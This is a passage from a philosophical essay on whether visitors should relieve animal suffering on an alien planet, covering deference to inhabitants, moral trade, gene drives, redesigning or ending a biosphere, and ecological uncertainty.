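| Individual organisms | Many worms die | All the worms die | Fewer grazers are born |
| Species | No loss | One species dies out | Possible loss, if grazers become a different kind of animal |
| Ecosystems | Probably little change | Some change, perhaps large | Some change, perhaps large |
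| Undirected natural processes | Slight interference | Permanent interference | People take over part of the grazers' evolution |
| Independent origin of life | No loss | No loss, since other native life survives | No loss of ancestry |

The independent origin is the hardest of these to damage, because visitors cannot change where the planet's life came from. They could end the lineage or replace it with organisms from Earth, but a genetically edited grazer would still descend from the planet's own first cells. People who value undirected evolution have a stronger objection. They could reasonably ask visitors to prefer a drug to a genetic change, or to leave some regions alone, though animals in those regions would then continue to suffer.

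### Would the same view forbid curing disease on Earth?

Health workers have spent decades trying to wipe out Guinea worm, a parasite that emerges slowly and painfully through the skin. The campaign looks wrong if every organism or species has a value that people must not destroy. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, similarly writes in Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* that rules protecting possible alien microbes seem to give them rights that people deny to microbes on Earth. He suspects that human health would always come first, whatever principle people adopted.

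Biocentrists can argue that people may kill a worm in self-defence, just as they may fight off a wolf without denying that wolves have value. But the grazers' worm doesn't threaten the visitors, so the argument would have to cover defending others too. Most people already accept defending others from worms when a vet deworms a stray dog. A biocentrist could say that people owe dogs special care because they domesticated them, but this wouldn't explain why people may also treat a wild fox for mange.

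Biocentrists can give a simpler answer by ranking living things, so that a worm's life has some value but less than a dog's or a person's freedom from severe pain. Ecocentrists can allow treatment while opposing extinction, and might ask doctors to keep a few Guinea worms alive in a laboratory if this could be done without hurting a host. Both answers permit a great deal of help on the grazers' planet. A biocentrist who forbids treatment there but allows it on Earth would have to say that a worm matters more because it is alien. McKay's argument doesn't support this, since it gives the extra weight to a whole tree of life, which would survive the treatment.

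## Does it matter if the planet already has a civilization?

Suppose the grazers share their planet with a technological species that has laws and vets. These inhabitants have known about the parasitic worm for centuries. They treat it in their livestock but not in the wild herds, much as most humans don't treat wild deer for parasites. Visitors from Earth arrive with a drug that would cure the herds, and the inhabitants tell them not to use it.

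### Who is responsible for the herds?

Cochrane and Cooke (2016), in *‘Humane Intervention’*, ask when outsiders may use military force to protect animals from a state. They borrow the political philosopher Simon Caney's theory of humanitarian intervention, in which a government has a right to rule only if it respects its residents' basic rights, and they count sentient animals among the residents. On this view, the state where an animal lives has the first duty to protect it. That duty passes to outsiders if the state seriously violates the animal's rights, or can't or won't prevent serious violations.

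There are also practical reasons to put the inhabitants first. They know the herds better than the visitors do, and they will have to live with the results long after the visitors leave. Palmer, who bases the duty to help an animal on having made it vulnerable, would also put the inhabitants first if their farms had pushed the herds onto poor land.

It is harder to say whether the inhabitants lose their authority by doing nothing. Cochrane and Cooke write about harm that humans inflict in farms, laboratories and hunts. A worm can't violate a grazer's rights, so inhabitants who ignore the worm aren't tolerating a violation. They may be failing in a duty to help, but if so, every government on Earth has failed in it too, and few people would conclude that well-meaning aliens could overrule those governments.

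Inhabitants who promote suffering have a weaker claim. If they bred fiercer predators and released them among the herds to entertain spectators, Cochrane and Cooke's argument would apply directly, and the inhabitants could not appeal to sovereignty. Even with a just cause, visitors could use force only if they had a reasonable chance of success, had seriously considered milder measures, would cause harm in proportion to the benefit, and had the approval of a legitimate authority. Cochrane and Cooke think nobody can meet the last condition at present, because no international body is responsible for protecting animals' rights and every state violates those rights on a massive scale. Americans alone kill more than nine billion land animals a year for food. Cochrane and Cooke also reject the objection that stopping some cruelty abroad is better than stopping none, because they think states should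 usually start at home, where they understand the causes better and don't have to fight another state. Visitors whose own society still had factory farms would therefore be badly placed to use force against a blood sport.

### Civilizations with the same aim or a different one

Murcko, whose objection Pearce answers on HedWeb, sorted advanced civilizations into three categories by their aims and methods. He had in mind species more intelligent than humans, but Pearce doubts that any are within reach. Any civilization that humans reach may well be less advanced than ours, since humans got there first. The categories are still useful, but they have different implications for who should act.

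Category A civilizations share Pearce's aim and his methods. Murcko thinks they might be common if there is a correct way to behave and intelligent beings tend to discover it. Humans could then leave the work to whoever is best at it, but he notes that if every civilization reasoned this way, nobody would act. Visitors to an inhabited planet can avoid this problem by finding out what the inhabitants are doing. If the inhabitants are already curing the herds, visitors can offer help and otherwise stay out of the way. If they want to cure the herds but have no drug, the visitors should give them one.

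Category B civilizations have the same aim but prefer other means. Murcko would trust a more intelligent species of this kind even if it decided that the best course included eliminating life on Earth. Pearce concedes only that such a civilization might take over the responsibility from a junior one, which is very different from agreeing to be exterminated. Suppose the inhabitants plan to sterilise the herds and let them die out, while the visitors would rather cure them with a drug. The inhabitants have the better claim to decide, but their plan can't be undone, so the visitors have good reason to press for a trial of the drug first.

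Civilizations in category C have different aims, and Murcko expects the most advanced of them to get its way, a possibility that Pearce calls disturbing. If the visitors to the grazers' planet were the stronger side, Murcko's reasoning would imply that they would prevail, but not that they should. Some inhabitants in this category may never have thought about the herds, and some may value wild nature as many humans do. Only those who want the animals to suffer resemble the breeders of fighting predators.

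### When should visitors defer?

The inhabitants might also be morally wiser than the visitors. Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, argue that humans should search for beings who reason well about morality and always act on their conclusions, which humans often fail to do. They think such beings probably exist. The median Earth-like planet is about two billion years older than Earth, and any civilization that has lasted a long time must have avoided destroying itself, so a kind of natural selection would favour civilizations with moral self-control.

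This is a reasonable argument that old civilizations would be good at avoiding nuclear war, but a much weaker one that they would care about grazers, which pose no such danger. A species could keep the peace among its own members for a million years without ever considering worms. Ćirković and Katić also leave open whether their superior beings would have superior moral knowledge. This matters a great deal because a being that always acts on a mistaken conclusion may do more harm than one that sometimes fails to act.

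Tomasik suspects that humans are more empathetic than the average civilization. One of his reasons is that humans seem far more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, probably because of parental care and trade, though he admits that any technological species might share some of this background. His other reason is that people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. The planet's inhabitants could say the same about their own morals, so this reason can't show whose morals are better. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* reports little progress on whether humans or other spacefaring species would have better values.

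In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom considers whether the preferences of very advanced civilizations might set norms that humans ought to follow. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that this relies on poorly supported assumptions, including that advanced minds of different kinds would think alike. Even if they did, visitors would need to know what the norms were, for example whether they forbade meddling on other species' planets or required relieving suffering wherever possible.

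Visitors have better grounds to defer to the inhabitants about facts than about morality. If the inhabitants' records show that two earlier attempts to cure the herds ended in famine, the visitors should take this very seriously. But if the inhabitants say that a grazer's pain doesn't matter, the visitors should ask for the argument, because a civilization's great age is little reason to agree with it. The visitors would have a better reason to trust the inhabitants if, in past moral disputes, they had eventually seen that the inhabitants were right. Ćirković and Katić themselves hope for moral education, and a good education leaves the pupil able to see why the teacher is right. Until the visitors can see this, deference is much safer when it means waiting than when it means helping to kill something.

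### Visitors who want to change Earth's predators

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They propose to rid humans, painlessly, of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to split into "collaborators" and "resisters". Similar aliens might have no interest in human culture but intend to alter lions, sharks and eagles so that none of them needs to kill. Many humans would refuse, whether the aliens offered to do this or simply announced it.

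Some people would refuse intervention because they love the animals as they are. *Reprogramming Predators*, an essay by Pearce from BLTC, the organisation he founded, describes how lions and tigers became symbols of strength and beauty, and how television turns their kills into family entertainment. Nussbaum's essay in The New York Review of Books describes the Romantic idea that wild nature can renew people worn out by society. People with these attachments would lose something if the visitors went ahead, but a zebra gains nothing from the lion's place in human culture. That place has not protected lions very well either. Pearce puts their numbers at about 30,000, down from 400,000 in 1950.

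A related objection is that a lion that never hunts might be worse off, or no longer really a lion. Pearce replies that nobody should preserve a trait that causes terrible suffering merely because it is natural. He adds that about a third of lion cubs die because males that take over a pride kill the previous male's young, so lions might also gain from being changed. This supports stopping the killing of cubs, but it does not show whether lions need to hunt to live well.

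Humans also depend on the ecosystems that predators help to regulate. If deer multiplied and ate the crops, people would go hungry, and so would the deer once they had stripped the forest. McMahan concedes that trying to end predation with present knowledge would be unwise, and he mentions the danger of overpopulation and hunger among animals. The visitors could answer this objection only with evidence that their plan would work.

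Distrust is just as reasonable, because humans could not check the visitors' motives, and visitors able to re-engineer sharks could probably re-engineer humans too. Cochrane and Cooke mention the fear that states will use humanitarian language to hide other ambitions, and people would fear the same from aliens. Animals would also suffer if the visitors were lying or incompetent. Announcing the plan on the day of arrival would deepen the distrust, though centuries of good behaviour might remove it.

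Finally, humans would say that Earth is theirs and that they have a right to decide. They clearly have a right to decide about their own minds and bodies, but their right to decide about the zebra is less clear. Williams treats humans as trustees for other animals rather than owners, and says they will always have this role because the animals will never be able to speak for themselves. Trustees have authority for the sake of those they look after, and can lose it through neglect. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams's view of loyalty to one's own species, but such loyalty doesn't make the zebra's suffering a private human matter.

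Eliezer Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* shows how far this reply could go. Aliens who have abolished their own pain find human pain intolerable and propose to remove it. When the human captain objects that humans have chosen to live this way, the aliens' representative answers that human children don't share the philosophy behind that choice and only want the pain to stop. Likewise, a zebra being killed by a lion has no theory about the value of wildness, and its human trustees would be refusing help on its behalf.

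The Golden Rule doesn't settle this question. Philosophy Now's *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* criticises a familiar use of the rule, in which people imagine powerful aliens farming humans and conclude that humans shouldn't farm animals. If alien visitors applied the rule to predators on Earth, they would get conflicting answers. They would want to be asked first if they were human, but would want someone to deal with the lion at once if they were a zebra.

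Pearce also reverses the case. The introduction to BLTC's *Reprogramming Predators* describes humans visiting a civilization whose wildlife parks have no predation, and asks whether the visitors should urge the park guardians to bring it back. Hardly anyone would say yes, and Pearce takes this to reveal a bias towards whatever already exists. But someone might leave the parks alone out of respect for their guardians, and could consistently want aliens to leave Earth alone for the same reason. The example is effective against the view that predation is good for the animals, but it doesn't show that outsiders may abolish predation without permission.

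If aliens visiting Earth should ask humans before intervening in nature, humans should also ask the inhabitants of another planet before intervening there. But if human fondness for lions is a poor reason to let zebras suffer, the inhabitants' fondness for their own wild herds is also a poor reason to let animals suffer, and human visitors may tell them so.

### Persuasion and trade

Visitors can begin by sharing what they know. The inhabitants may have assumed that the grazers feel nothing, and good evidence that they do feel might be enough to persuade them. Tomasik hopes that humans might persuade aliens to be more humane, though he is writing about aliens who simulate nature on computers. He also argues for compromising with humans who want to settle space, partly because hostility could turn a concern that most people share into a hated cause. The same reason applies here, since inhabitants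 who first heard about the grazers' suffering from an invading army might never take it seriously.

Visitors could also hand over the drug and let the inhabitants decide whether to use it. This respects their authority as long as they can test the drug and refuse it without penalty. In *Nature Without Suffering*, Bruers, Davis and colleagues favour turning carnivores into herbivores over other ways of ending predation, partly because it is the most likely to win democratic support among humans. Visitors could likewise develop a tool that the inhabitants would vote for, even if another would relieve slightly more suffering. Some tools, such as a method of sterilising herds, would be too dangerous to hand over because the inhabitants could use them on one another.

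If argument fails, the two sides may still be able to trade. Ord explains in *Moral Trade* that people with different moral views can make deals that both think improve the world. In an example on the EA Forum, a man who cares most about animals agrees to give to an anti-poverty charity, and in return a man who cares most about poverty becomes a vegetarian. The visitors might offer to protect the planet from asteroids if the inhabitants treat the herds.

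Tomasik expects gains from trade whenever each extra bit of control is worth less to a civilization than the last. Suppose the value the inhabitants place on running their wilderness rises with the square root of the share they control. Letting the visitors treat the herds on a tenth of it would then cost them

1 − √0.9 ≈ 0.05

or about 5% of that value. To visitors who care equally about every grazer, it is worth a full 10% of what they came for. The first concessions are therefore cheap, but they become dearer. Giving up the last tenth would cost the inhabitants √0.1, or about 32%, so a deal that covers part of the planet is much more likely than one that covers all of it.

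*Counterfactual Trust* (2014) raises the question of whether each side in a moral trade will do what it has promised. The visitors would also want to know whether the inhabitants would have treated the herds anyway. Worse, once the inhabitants learned that visitors pay to reduce suffering, they could threaten to spread the worm unless they received more. Visitors can make this less tempting by paying only for improvements on the conditions they found, and by refusing to pay anyone who has deliberately made things worse. They also have to keep threats out of their own offers, so they could fairly promise to deflect asteroids in exchange for treatment of the herds, but it would be extortion to promise not to drop one.

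### Acting where nobody has a claim

Visitors wouldn't need a treaty to give some kinds of help. A tourist who pulls a fawn out of a canal doesn't ask the government first, and visitors could likewise save a drowning grazer unless they had good reason to think the rescue would harm someone. The civilization's authority over the herds mostly covers policy, such as whether to eradicate a parasite or change how many young are born.

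Larger projects might be possible in places that nobody claims. If the inhabitants live on one continent and have never crossed the ocean, the visitors could treat herds on another without overruling anybody. They would still have to respect the animals' own claims to their territory and keep the effects on that continent. A drug that spread through rivers or migrating animals would soon reach the inhabited one.

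A place with no owner may also matter to those who live elsewhere. No state owns the high seas, but many humans would be angry to learn that aliens had altered the sharks there. The inhabitants might feel the same about the far continent, so visitors who can talk to them should tell them before starting. Liking to think of the distant herds as wild is a weak reason to leave the grazers in pain. But if the inhabitants plan to settle there within a generation, or know of a bird that carries seeds across the ocean, they have a stake in what happens, and the visitors need to bargain with them again.

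## Should a biosphere be redesigned, relieved in part or brought to an end?

Visitors who have the inhabitants' consent, or who find a planet with nobody to ask, still have to decide what to do for the animals. They could cure one disease and leave, or alter every species so that its members suffer less. Some moral theories seem to imply that they should let the animals die out.

### Six options

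The table lists the options in order of how much they change, starting with the least. The fourth, redesign, means changing organisms or ecosystems so that life continues with much less suffering. The last two are ways of ending a biosphere, which means ending either its sentient life or all its life.

| Option | What it requires | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the planet alone | Nothing | Nothing | All the suffering |
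| Treating particular diseases or parasites | A drug or vaccine and a way to deliver it | Those diseases | Hunger, predation and surplus young |
| Regulating fertility | A contraceptive or genetic change that suits each species, and regular counts | Many early deaths and some hunger | Predation, disease and injury |
| Rewriting organisms | Detailed knowledge of heredity, nerves, digestion and behaviour | Severe pain, and predation if predators can live on plants | Whatever the changes miss |
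| Preventing reproduction until sentient life ends | Contraception that reaches every sentient species | All suffering, once the last animal dies | Plants, microbes and the hardships of the last generation |
| Sterilising the planet | Enough heat, radiation or poison to kill everything | All suffering, and any chance that it evolves again | No life |

A drug against one parasite leaves the surplus of young in place and may add to hunger, whereas fertility control reduces the surplus. But if a pair has 10 young instead of 100, each must be ten times as likely to survive, or the population will collapse. Johannsen (2020), in *Editing Nature*, would therefore like to change animals so that they have fewer young and put more energy into each one.

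Wildlife managers already use immunocontraception, a vaccine that makes a female's immune system block fertilisation, on elephants and wild horses. Over many generations, any contraceptive selects for animals that resist it. If one grazer in a thousand can still breed normally, her descendants will eventually make up most of the herd. Managers who want a smaller herd can switch to another contraceptive when this happens. Anyone trying to end sentient life with contraceptives would have to reach every breeding population, including those in caves and ocean trenches. If plants and microbes survive, sentient animals might evolve again, so someone determined to prevent all future suffering has a reason to prefer sterilising the whole planet.

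### How a gene drive works

An animal that reproduces sexually usually has two copies of each gene and passes one of them on at random. If scientists edit one copy in one animal, about half its young inherit the edit, which stays rare unless it helps its carriers. A gene drive changes the odds. The US National Academies define gene drives as systems of "biased inheritance", in which a genetic element passes from parent to offspring more often than usual. The best-studied kind uses CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, and works as follows:

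1. Scientists insert the edit into a chromosome, together with genes for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and for a guide molecule that matches the ordinary version of the target.
2. The edited animal mates with a wild one, and some of their young inherit one edited chromosome and one ordinary one.
3. In the cells that will make a young animal's eggs or sperm, the guide leads Cas9 to the ordinary chromosome, and Cas9 cuts it.
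4. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the edited chromosome, which adds the edit, Cas9 and the guide to the other one.
5. Nearly all that animal's young inherit the drive, and the same thing happens in the next generation.

Let *q* be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive, and *c* the share of cuts that end in successful copying. If animals mate at random and the drive doesn't harm its carriers, its share in the next generation is

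*q*′ = *q* + *cq*(1 − *q*)

A drive that starts in 1% of gene copies reaches 99% in ten generations if *c* is 0.9, but stays at about 1% if *c* is zero. Ten generations take less than a year in mosquitoes but two centuries in an animal that breeds at age twenty.

*Finding the perfect promoter for Cas9 in homing gene drives* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that laboratories have made such drives work in fruit flies, mosquitoes, yeast and mice, but that nobody has yet used one in the wild. One obstacle is that cells sometimes glue the cut ends together without copying anything, and this is the main form of repair in mammals. Gluing can change the target so that the guide no longer matches it, and the animal's descendants inherit the resistance. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* describes a drive in mice that worked only in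 females and reached at most 70% of their young. That corresponds to a *c* of 0.4 in females and zero in males, so the same spread would take about 45 generations.

Alien animals might not meet the conditions that these steps depend on. If the grazers reproduced by budding, an edited chromosome would never meet an ordinary one, and the edit would pass only to the edited animal's own descendants. Cas9 recognises DNA, so visitors to a planet with a different hereditary molecule would need to learn how it stores information and build a tool to cut it at a chosen place. The grazers' cells would also have to repair the cut by copying from the partner chromosome, and the visitors would have to know which genes to change. If any of these conditions were not met, the visitors would have to rely on drugs and contraceptives, or release altered animals and hope that they outbred the rest.

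Johannsen prefers gene drives to fences and feeding stations because most of the harm from gene drives falls on a few laboratory animals at the start. That harm can be serious. In 1985 the US Department of Agriculture put a human growth hormone gene into pigs, and all 19 that reached maturity were sterile. Some also had ulcers, arthritis or deformities. Johannsen suggests beginning with animals that probably feel nothing, such as insects, and testing first with "daisy-chain" drives, whose linked parts drop out over generations, which stops the spread. On another planet, visitors might not know of any animal that they could safely assume feels nothing.

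Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped to develop CRISPR gene drives, asks whether people who could use them to prevent animal suffering but don't are responsible for that suffering. Redesigning a biosphere would be a far larger project than his proposal to use a gene drive on Earth to wipe out the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals.

### Pearce's choice between retirement and reprogramming

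In *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, a lecture at University College London, Pearce (2025) describes two ways to rescue a planet of suffering animals, "retirement" and "reprogramming". Retirement, which he calls "politically unacceptable", would end the animals' kind of life. Reprogramming would let it continue without the suffering.

Pearce's model for reprogramming is a plan for Earth. People would at first keep predators apart from their prey and feed the predators cultured meat, then later genetically edit them to live on plants. Contraceptive vaccines and adjustable gene drives would limit populations in place of hunger and predation. Pearce would also spread favourable versions of genes that affect pain, including SCN9A, which he calls "the volume knob for pain". He would start with pilot studies in small biospheres without predators.

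Retirement could be "politically unacceptable" without being morally wrong. In *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*, Pearce (2026) asks again whether life should be reprogrammed or retired, and adds "What's the difference?" This time he also proposes a moral safeguard, which is to write the "sanctity of all sentient life" into law and computer code. Such a rule would forbid killing all the grazers on a planet. It might not forbid giving every grazer a contraceptive and letting the last ones die of old age, since that kills none of them. To rule this out, the law would have to protect species or future generations as well as living animals.

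### Could animals without pain avoid injury?

Pearce wants to replace pain with "gradients of bliss". A reprogrammed animal would always feel good, but better at some times than at others. If it stepped on a hot stone, its mood would fall from wonderful to merely pleasant, and the fall would make it step off. Suppose an animal's feelings now range from −10 to 10. If its behaviour depends only on differences between feelings, adding 11 to each would shift the range to 1 to 21 without changing any of its choices.

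Nobody knows whether brains work like this. People born without a working SCN9A gene feel no pain, and many injure themselves badly as children. But because they lack the warning signal entirely, their injuries are evidence against removing pain, not against replacing it with something else.

Johannsen considers a less ambitious change, which would let animals sense pain without minding it much. In two studies, researchers altered mice so that they still felt pain but found it less unpleasant, or not unpleasant at all. He sees several drawbacks. The mice might be worse at learning which places are dangerous, because real suffering is more memorable than mild discomfort. Their lives would also be less bad but not necessarily good, and dulling one kind of feeling may dull others, as some people report of anxiety medication.

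Johannsen suggests that a gene drive might switch off suffering only in the first weeks of life, when most of the young die, so the few survivors would have normal feelings as adults. This would suit fish larvae, which survive mainly by luck, better than turtle hatchlings, which have to hurry past gulls. He regards all such changes as second best, for use if changing how animals feed and breed proves impossible or too dangerous.

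Visitors might also be unable to tell whether a change to gradients had worked. An animal whose feelings ranged from 1 to 21 would make the same choices as one whose feelings ranged from −10 to 10, so visitors could not tell them apart with the kind of experiment biologists use on hermit crabs. Visitors would need to know how the animals' tissue produces feelings and what makes a feeling neutral, which nobody knows even for humans.

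The change might not last, either. If severe pain helps grazers survive, any mutation that restores it will tend to spread. Tomasik adds on his website, Reducing Suffering, that lowering pain sensitivity across all animals would dramatically change ecosystems.

### The argument for ending a biosphere

Negative utilitarians think people should minimise suffering, and the strictest think nothing else matters. On O'Brien's measure, an Earth-like planet with a billion years left has about 19 quadrillion years of suffering ahead. A redesign that removed 99% of it would leave 190 trillion years. Ending sentient life through contraception within a few decades would prevent almost all of it, so the strict view favours ending the biosphere over any redesign that isn't nearly perfect. People who think happiness can outweigh suffering would agree only if the animals' lives were bad on balance and nobody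 could make them good.

According to Knutsson (2017), the most common argument against negative utilitarianism is that it seems to imply that anyone able to destroy the world should do so. Few people who hear this conclusion accept it, and those who reject it do so for different reasons.

One objection to ending a biosphere is that it means killing animals that want to live. A grazer that runs from a fire is trying to survive, and someone who burned it to spare it later suffering would be overriding that. Preventing births avoids this objection but can also cause suffering. Some animals want to raise young and would be unable to. Predators would starve as their prey died out, unless the visitors fed them or stopped them from breeding first, and the last members of a herd might spend years alone.

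Ending the biosphere would also prevent all future enjoyment. In *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, Johannsen argues that the vast majority of sentient wild animals have bad lives, but that most of the few that reach maturity probably have lives worth living. If the same is true of the grazers, ending the biosphere would spare a great many young from bad lives but would also prevent the good lives of adults. Someone who wants to preserve the adults' enjoyment has a reason to try reducing brood sizes first.

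Ending the biosphere might also prevent an intelligent species from evolving. Humans came late in the history of Earth's animals, so intelligence may still evolve on a planet that now has only grazers. That could be good or bad, because a civilization might relieve its neighbours' suffering or create far more. Redesign could also prevent such a species from evolving. If visitors decided which grazers bred, intelligence would evolve only if the visitors allowed it.

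Ending a biosphere by mistake would be permanent. If the visitors first spend a thousand years studying the planet, the delay allows 19 billion years of suffering by O'Brien's measure, a millionth of the total ahead. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it brings more than about a one in a million chance of discovering that ending the biosphere would have been a mistake as bad as all the suffering ahead. The worth of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. It doesn't justify waiting forever, since the chance of learning something decisive falls as the research goes on. Visitors can treat diseases in the meantime. Option value also counts against some redesigns, because a gene drive that has spread to every herd may be impossible to reverse.

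Finally, people disagree deeply about whether ending a biosphere could ever be right. Opponents could never reverse it once it was done, but if the biosphere were kept, supporters could still argue for ending it later. That is a better reason to reject retirement for now than the fact that it would be unpopular.

### The logic of the logger

The same dispute exists about forests on Earth. In *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, John and Sebo (2020) discuss what they call the logic of the logger, the argument that if most wild animals' lives are bad, people have a reason to destroy their habitats. In the weak version, destroying habitats is permissible because it isn't bad for fewer miserable animals to exist, while in the strong version, which follows from classical utilitarianism, it is required. Tomasik, for example, has argued that people should generally welcome the loss of wildlife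 habitat.

Some critics reply that nobody knows whether wild lives are bad on balance. Others reply that destroying a habitat can have unpredictable effects on the animals in neighbouring habitats. John and Sebo sympathise with both replies but add a less familiar one. They are utilitarians about what makes an act right, but they think most people will do more good if they don't decide everything by calculating. People who kill animals, even for the animals' sake, may come to see them as expendable and then treat other animals worse. They may also become too quick to judge that killing is justified.

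The evidence for this comes mainly from studies of meat-eating, in which people reduce their discomfort by believing that the animals they eat have less of a mind. John and Sebo infer that destroying habitats would have a similar effect. This is plausible for loggers and hunters, but a team that spent decades studying grazers and then, out of pity, stopped them from breeding might not come to despise them. Tomasik also objects that holding back could teach people to neglect suffering. John and Sebo answer that people can learn both urgency and respect by treating sick animals and researching safe ways to help.

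They then compare three futures for Earth. People could learn to live with wild animals and help them where possible, but might slide back into indifference. People could take animals into something like enormous sanctuaries, but these might turn into zoos. Or people could carefully let the animals die out, which might teach people to respond to suffering by eliminating those who suffer. Aiming for the good version of any of these futures doesn't guarantee it.

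They tentatively conclude that the logic of the logger fails "at present". They would spend the next few decades on research and on improving animals' moral and political standing, though they admit that waiting leaves an immense amount of suffering in place. They might change their minds if wild lives turned out to be bad enough. Their conclusion therefore gives visitors a reason to postpone ending a biosphere, but not to rule it out permanently.

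In discussions about seeding planets, another form of the argument is that if it is wrong to create wild animals because they would suffer, it must be right to get rid of those that exist, which is absurd. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* answers that a person can condemn conceiving a child in order to abandon it and still not want orphans killed. Living animals generally try to avoid death, so killing them frustrates a wish that animals never created do not have.

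This is a good answer where ending a biosphere means killing, but contraception neither kills the grazers nor creates new ones. Someone who opposes seeding a planet with life because its animals would have bad lives needs a further reason to oppose using contraception to prevent equally bad lives among the grazers' descendants. Two possible reasons are the interests of the living grazers and the hope of making their descendants' lives good.

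### What different moral views would choose

Suppose the visitors can choose between a redesign that leaves a little suffering, contraception that ends sentient life without distress, and a painless death for every animal at once.

| View | Redesign | Preventing all births | Killing every animal painlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism: maximise happiness minus suffering | Best if the new lives are good on balance | Only if the lives would be bad | Only if the lives would be bad, or happier beings would replace them |
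| Strict negative utilitarianism: minimise suffering | Second best | Best, unless killing is quicker | Best if it is quicker |
| No happiness can outweigh the worst agony | Best if it removes all such agony and leaves good lives | Best if some agony would remain | The same as preventing births |
| Animal rights | Allowed if it respects the rights of the animals involved | Doubtful, since it interferes with their bodies | Forbidden |
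| Person-affecting: an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone | Good for living animals that benefit | Bad for living animals that want young | Bad for animals that would have had good lives |

Classical utilitarians often use the world-destruction argument against negative utilitarians, but Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem. Under classical utilitarianism, it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total happiness was slightly greater. The same reasoning could support killing all the grazers, even after a successful redesign, to make room for something happier. In his lecture, Pearce raises the extreme case of a "utilitronium shockwave" that converts matter into whatever produces the most pleasure.

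In the same lecture, he suggests that negative utilitarianism might lead instead to intelligent life based on gradients of bliss. That fits the strict view only if the redesign ends all suffering permanently. Otherwise, an empty planet is safer. A negative utilitarian could still campaign for redesign on practical grounds, because a proposal that everyone blocks would not relieve any suffering. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) changes the theory by basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it no longer requires people to end all sentient life. How far this protects a biosphere depends on what animals need. If a living grazer needs to go on living, killing it is a harm, but a grazer that is never conceived has no needs.

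Defenders of animal rights can most easily rule out killing the animals. They find redesign harder to judge, because editing an embryo or vaccinating a mother affects the mother's body without her consent, although vets do much the same to wild animals that need treatment. Kianpour and Paez examine whether animal rights permit "paradise engineering", which includes modifying the animals themselves, in a paper announced in *Nouvelle publication* by GRÉEA, a Canadian research group.

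On person-affecting views, preventing a happy grazer's conception isn't worse for her, because she never exists. These views therefore give little reason to prefer either a planet of contented grazers or an empty one. Many people who hold them add that it is bad to create a miserable animal, which gives them a reason to prevent the old kind of life but not to replace it with happy grazers. The choice between redesign and an empty planet would have to depend on the needs of the animals already alive, and if those animals want to breed, that favours redesign.

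### Helped or replaced?

A grazer that takes a drug and recovers is better off than before. A gene drive benefits individuals less obviously. If visitors edit an embryo to reduce the pain it will feel, the same animal might have developed without the edit, so it is reasonable to say that they helped her. After several generations, however, the grazers will be animals that would never have existed without the intervention, like those on O'Brien's island of plant-eaters. The animals that would have suffered are not better off, because others live in their place.

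Redesign may not help the species any more than it helps the individuals. Dogs descend from wolves, and many of them have easier lives, but breeding dogs didn't help wolves. A predator redesigned to eat leaves and have two young a year might likewise be a new kind of animal descended from the old one. Making the change slowly doesn't avoid this problem, since a thousand small edits can produce a different animal just as one large edit can.

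Redesign may still be worthwhile even though it changes which animals are born. Parents who move away from a polluted city before conceiving also change which child they have, and most people still think they have a good reason to move. The reason is that a better life takes the place of a worse one. But that would be equally true if visitors let the grazers die out and then stocked the planet with contented animals they had made.

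Pearce's question about how redesign differs from retirement is therefore fair. There may be no difference for the future animals, because they owe their existence to the change in both cases. The difference is large for the grazers alive now, because they can raise young only under redesign.

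## Could the reshaping of an unfamiliar biosphere be trusted to work?

Suppose the visitors choose redesign and release a genetic change that gives the grazers smaller broods, expecting fewer calves to starve. Predators that run short of calves may turn to another species, and the uneaten grass may feed a rival grazer with even larger broods. The planet could end up with more suffering than before, and the visitors might not find out for centuries.

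Delon and Purves (2018), in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, argue that people are in this position with any large intervention in nature. They accept that people have a reason to prevent suffering, but hold that nobody has grounds to predict that such an intervention would reduce suffering rather than increase it. They criticize Johannsen's plan for smaller broods and Pearce's plan to turn predators into plant-eaters, but do not object to small interventions such as freeing a deer from a fence.

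### The argument from ignorance

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A large intervention is justified only if people can be confident that it won't make matters worse.
2. Its effect on suffering depends on how the whole ecosystem responds.
3. Nobody can predict that response well enough, now or in the foreseeable future.
4. So no large intervention is justified at present.

Even McMahan, Horta and Tomasik, who all want people to help wild animals, accept some version of Premise 1. Premise 3 relies on the view, now common among ecologists, that an ecosystem can settle into any of several lasting states, or regimes. A shallow lake may stay clear for decades while fertiliser drains into it, then turn murky within a few seasons and stay murky even after farmers use less fertiliser. In ecology, resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb without such a shift.

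Delon and Purves think the proposed interventions would reduce resilience and so make ecosystems even harder to predict. An ecosystem can better withstand the loss of one species when others do the same job, such as keeping grazers in check, but a predator altered to eat leaves would no longer do that job. Species with large broods also recover quickly from droughts and epidemics, though individuals suffer terribly. Smaller broods would remove that protection unless each animal became hardier.

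Delon and Purves conclude that large interventions are as likely to worsen wild animal suffering as to reduce it. This alone isn't an argument against intervening, because if the chances are equal and the possible gains and losses are the same size, the expected effect is zero. They need further reasons to oppose intervention, and they offer several: causing harm may be worse than allowing it, many people value wild nature for its own sake, and the money might do more good if spent on reforming factory farms.

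Delon and Purves also quote Savulescu and Persson's claim that a complex system is much easier to damage than to improve. That is true of a watch, whose purpose everyone agrees on, but an ecosystem can lose most of its species without its animals suffering more in total, since there may be far fewer of them. Delon and Purves answer that ecological damage may have other large effects that nobody can foresee, and that this reply assumes the lost lives weren't worth living. So they make a good case that people have no reason to expect success, but a weaker one that people should expect harm.

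### Why even the direction is uncertain

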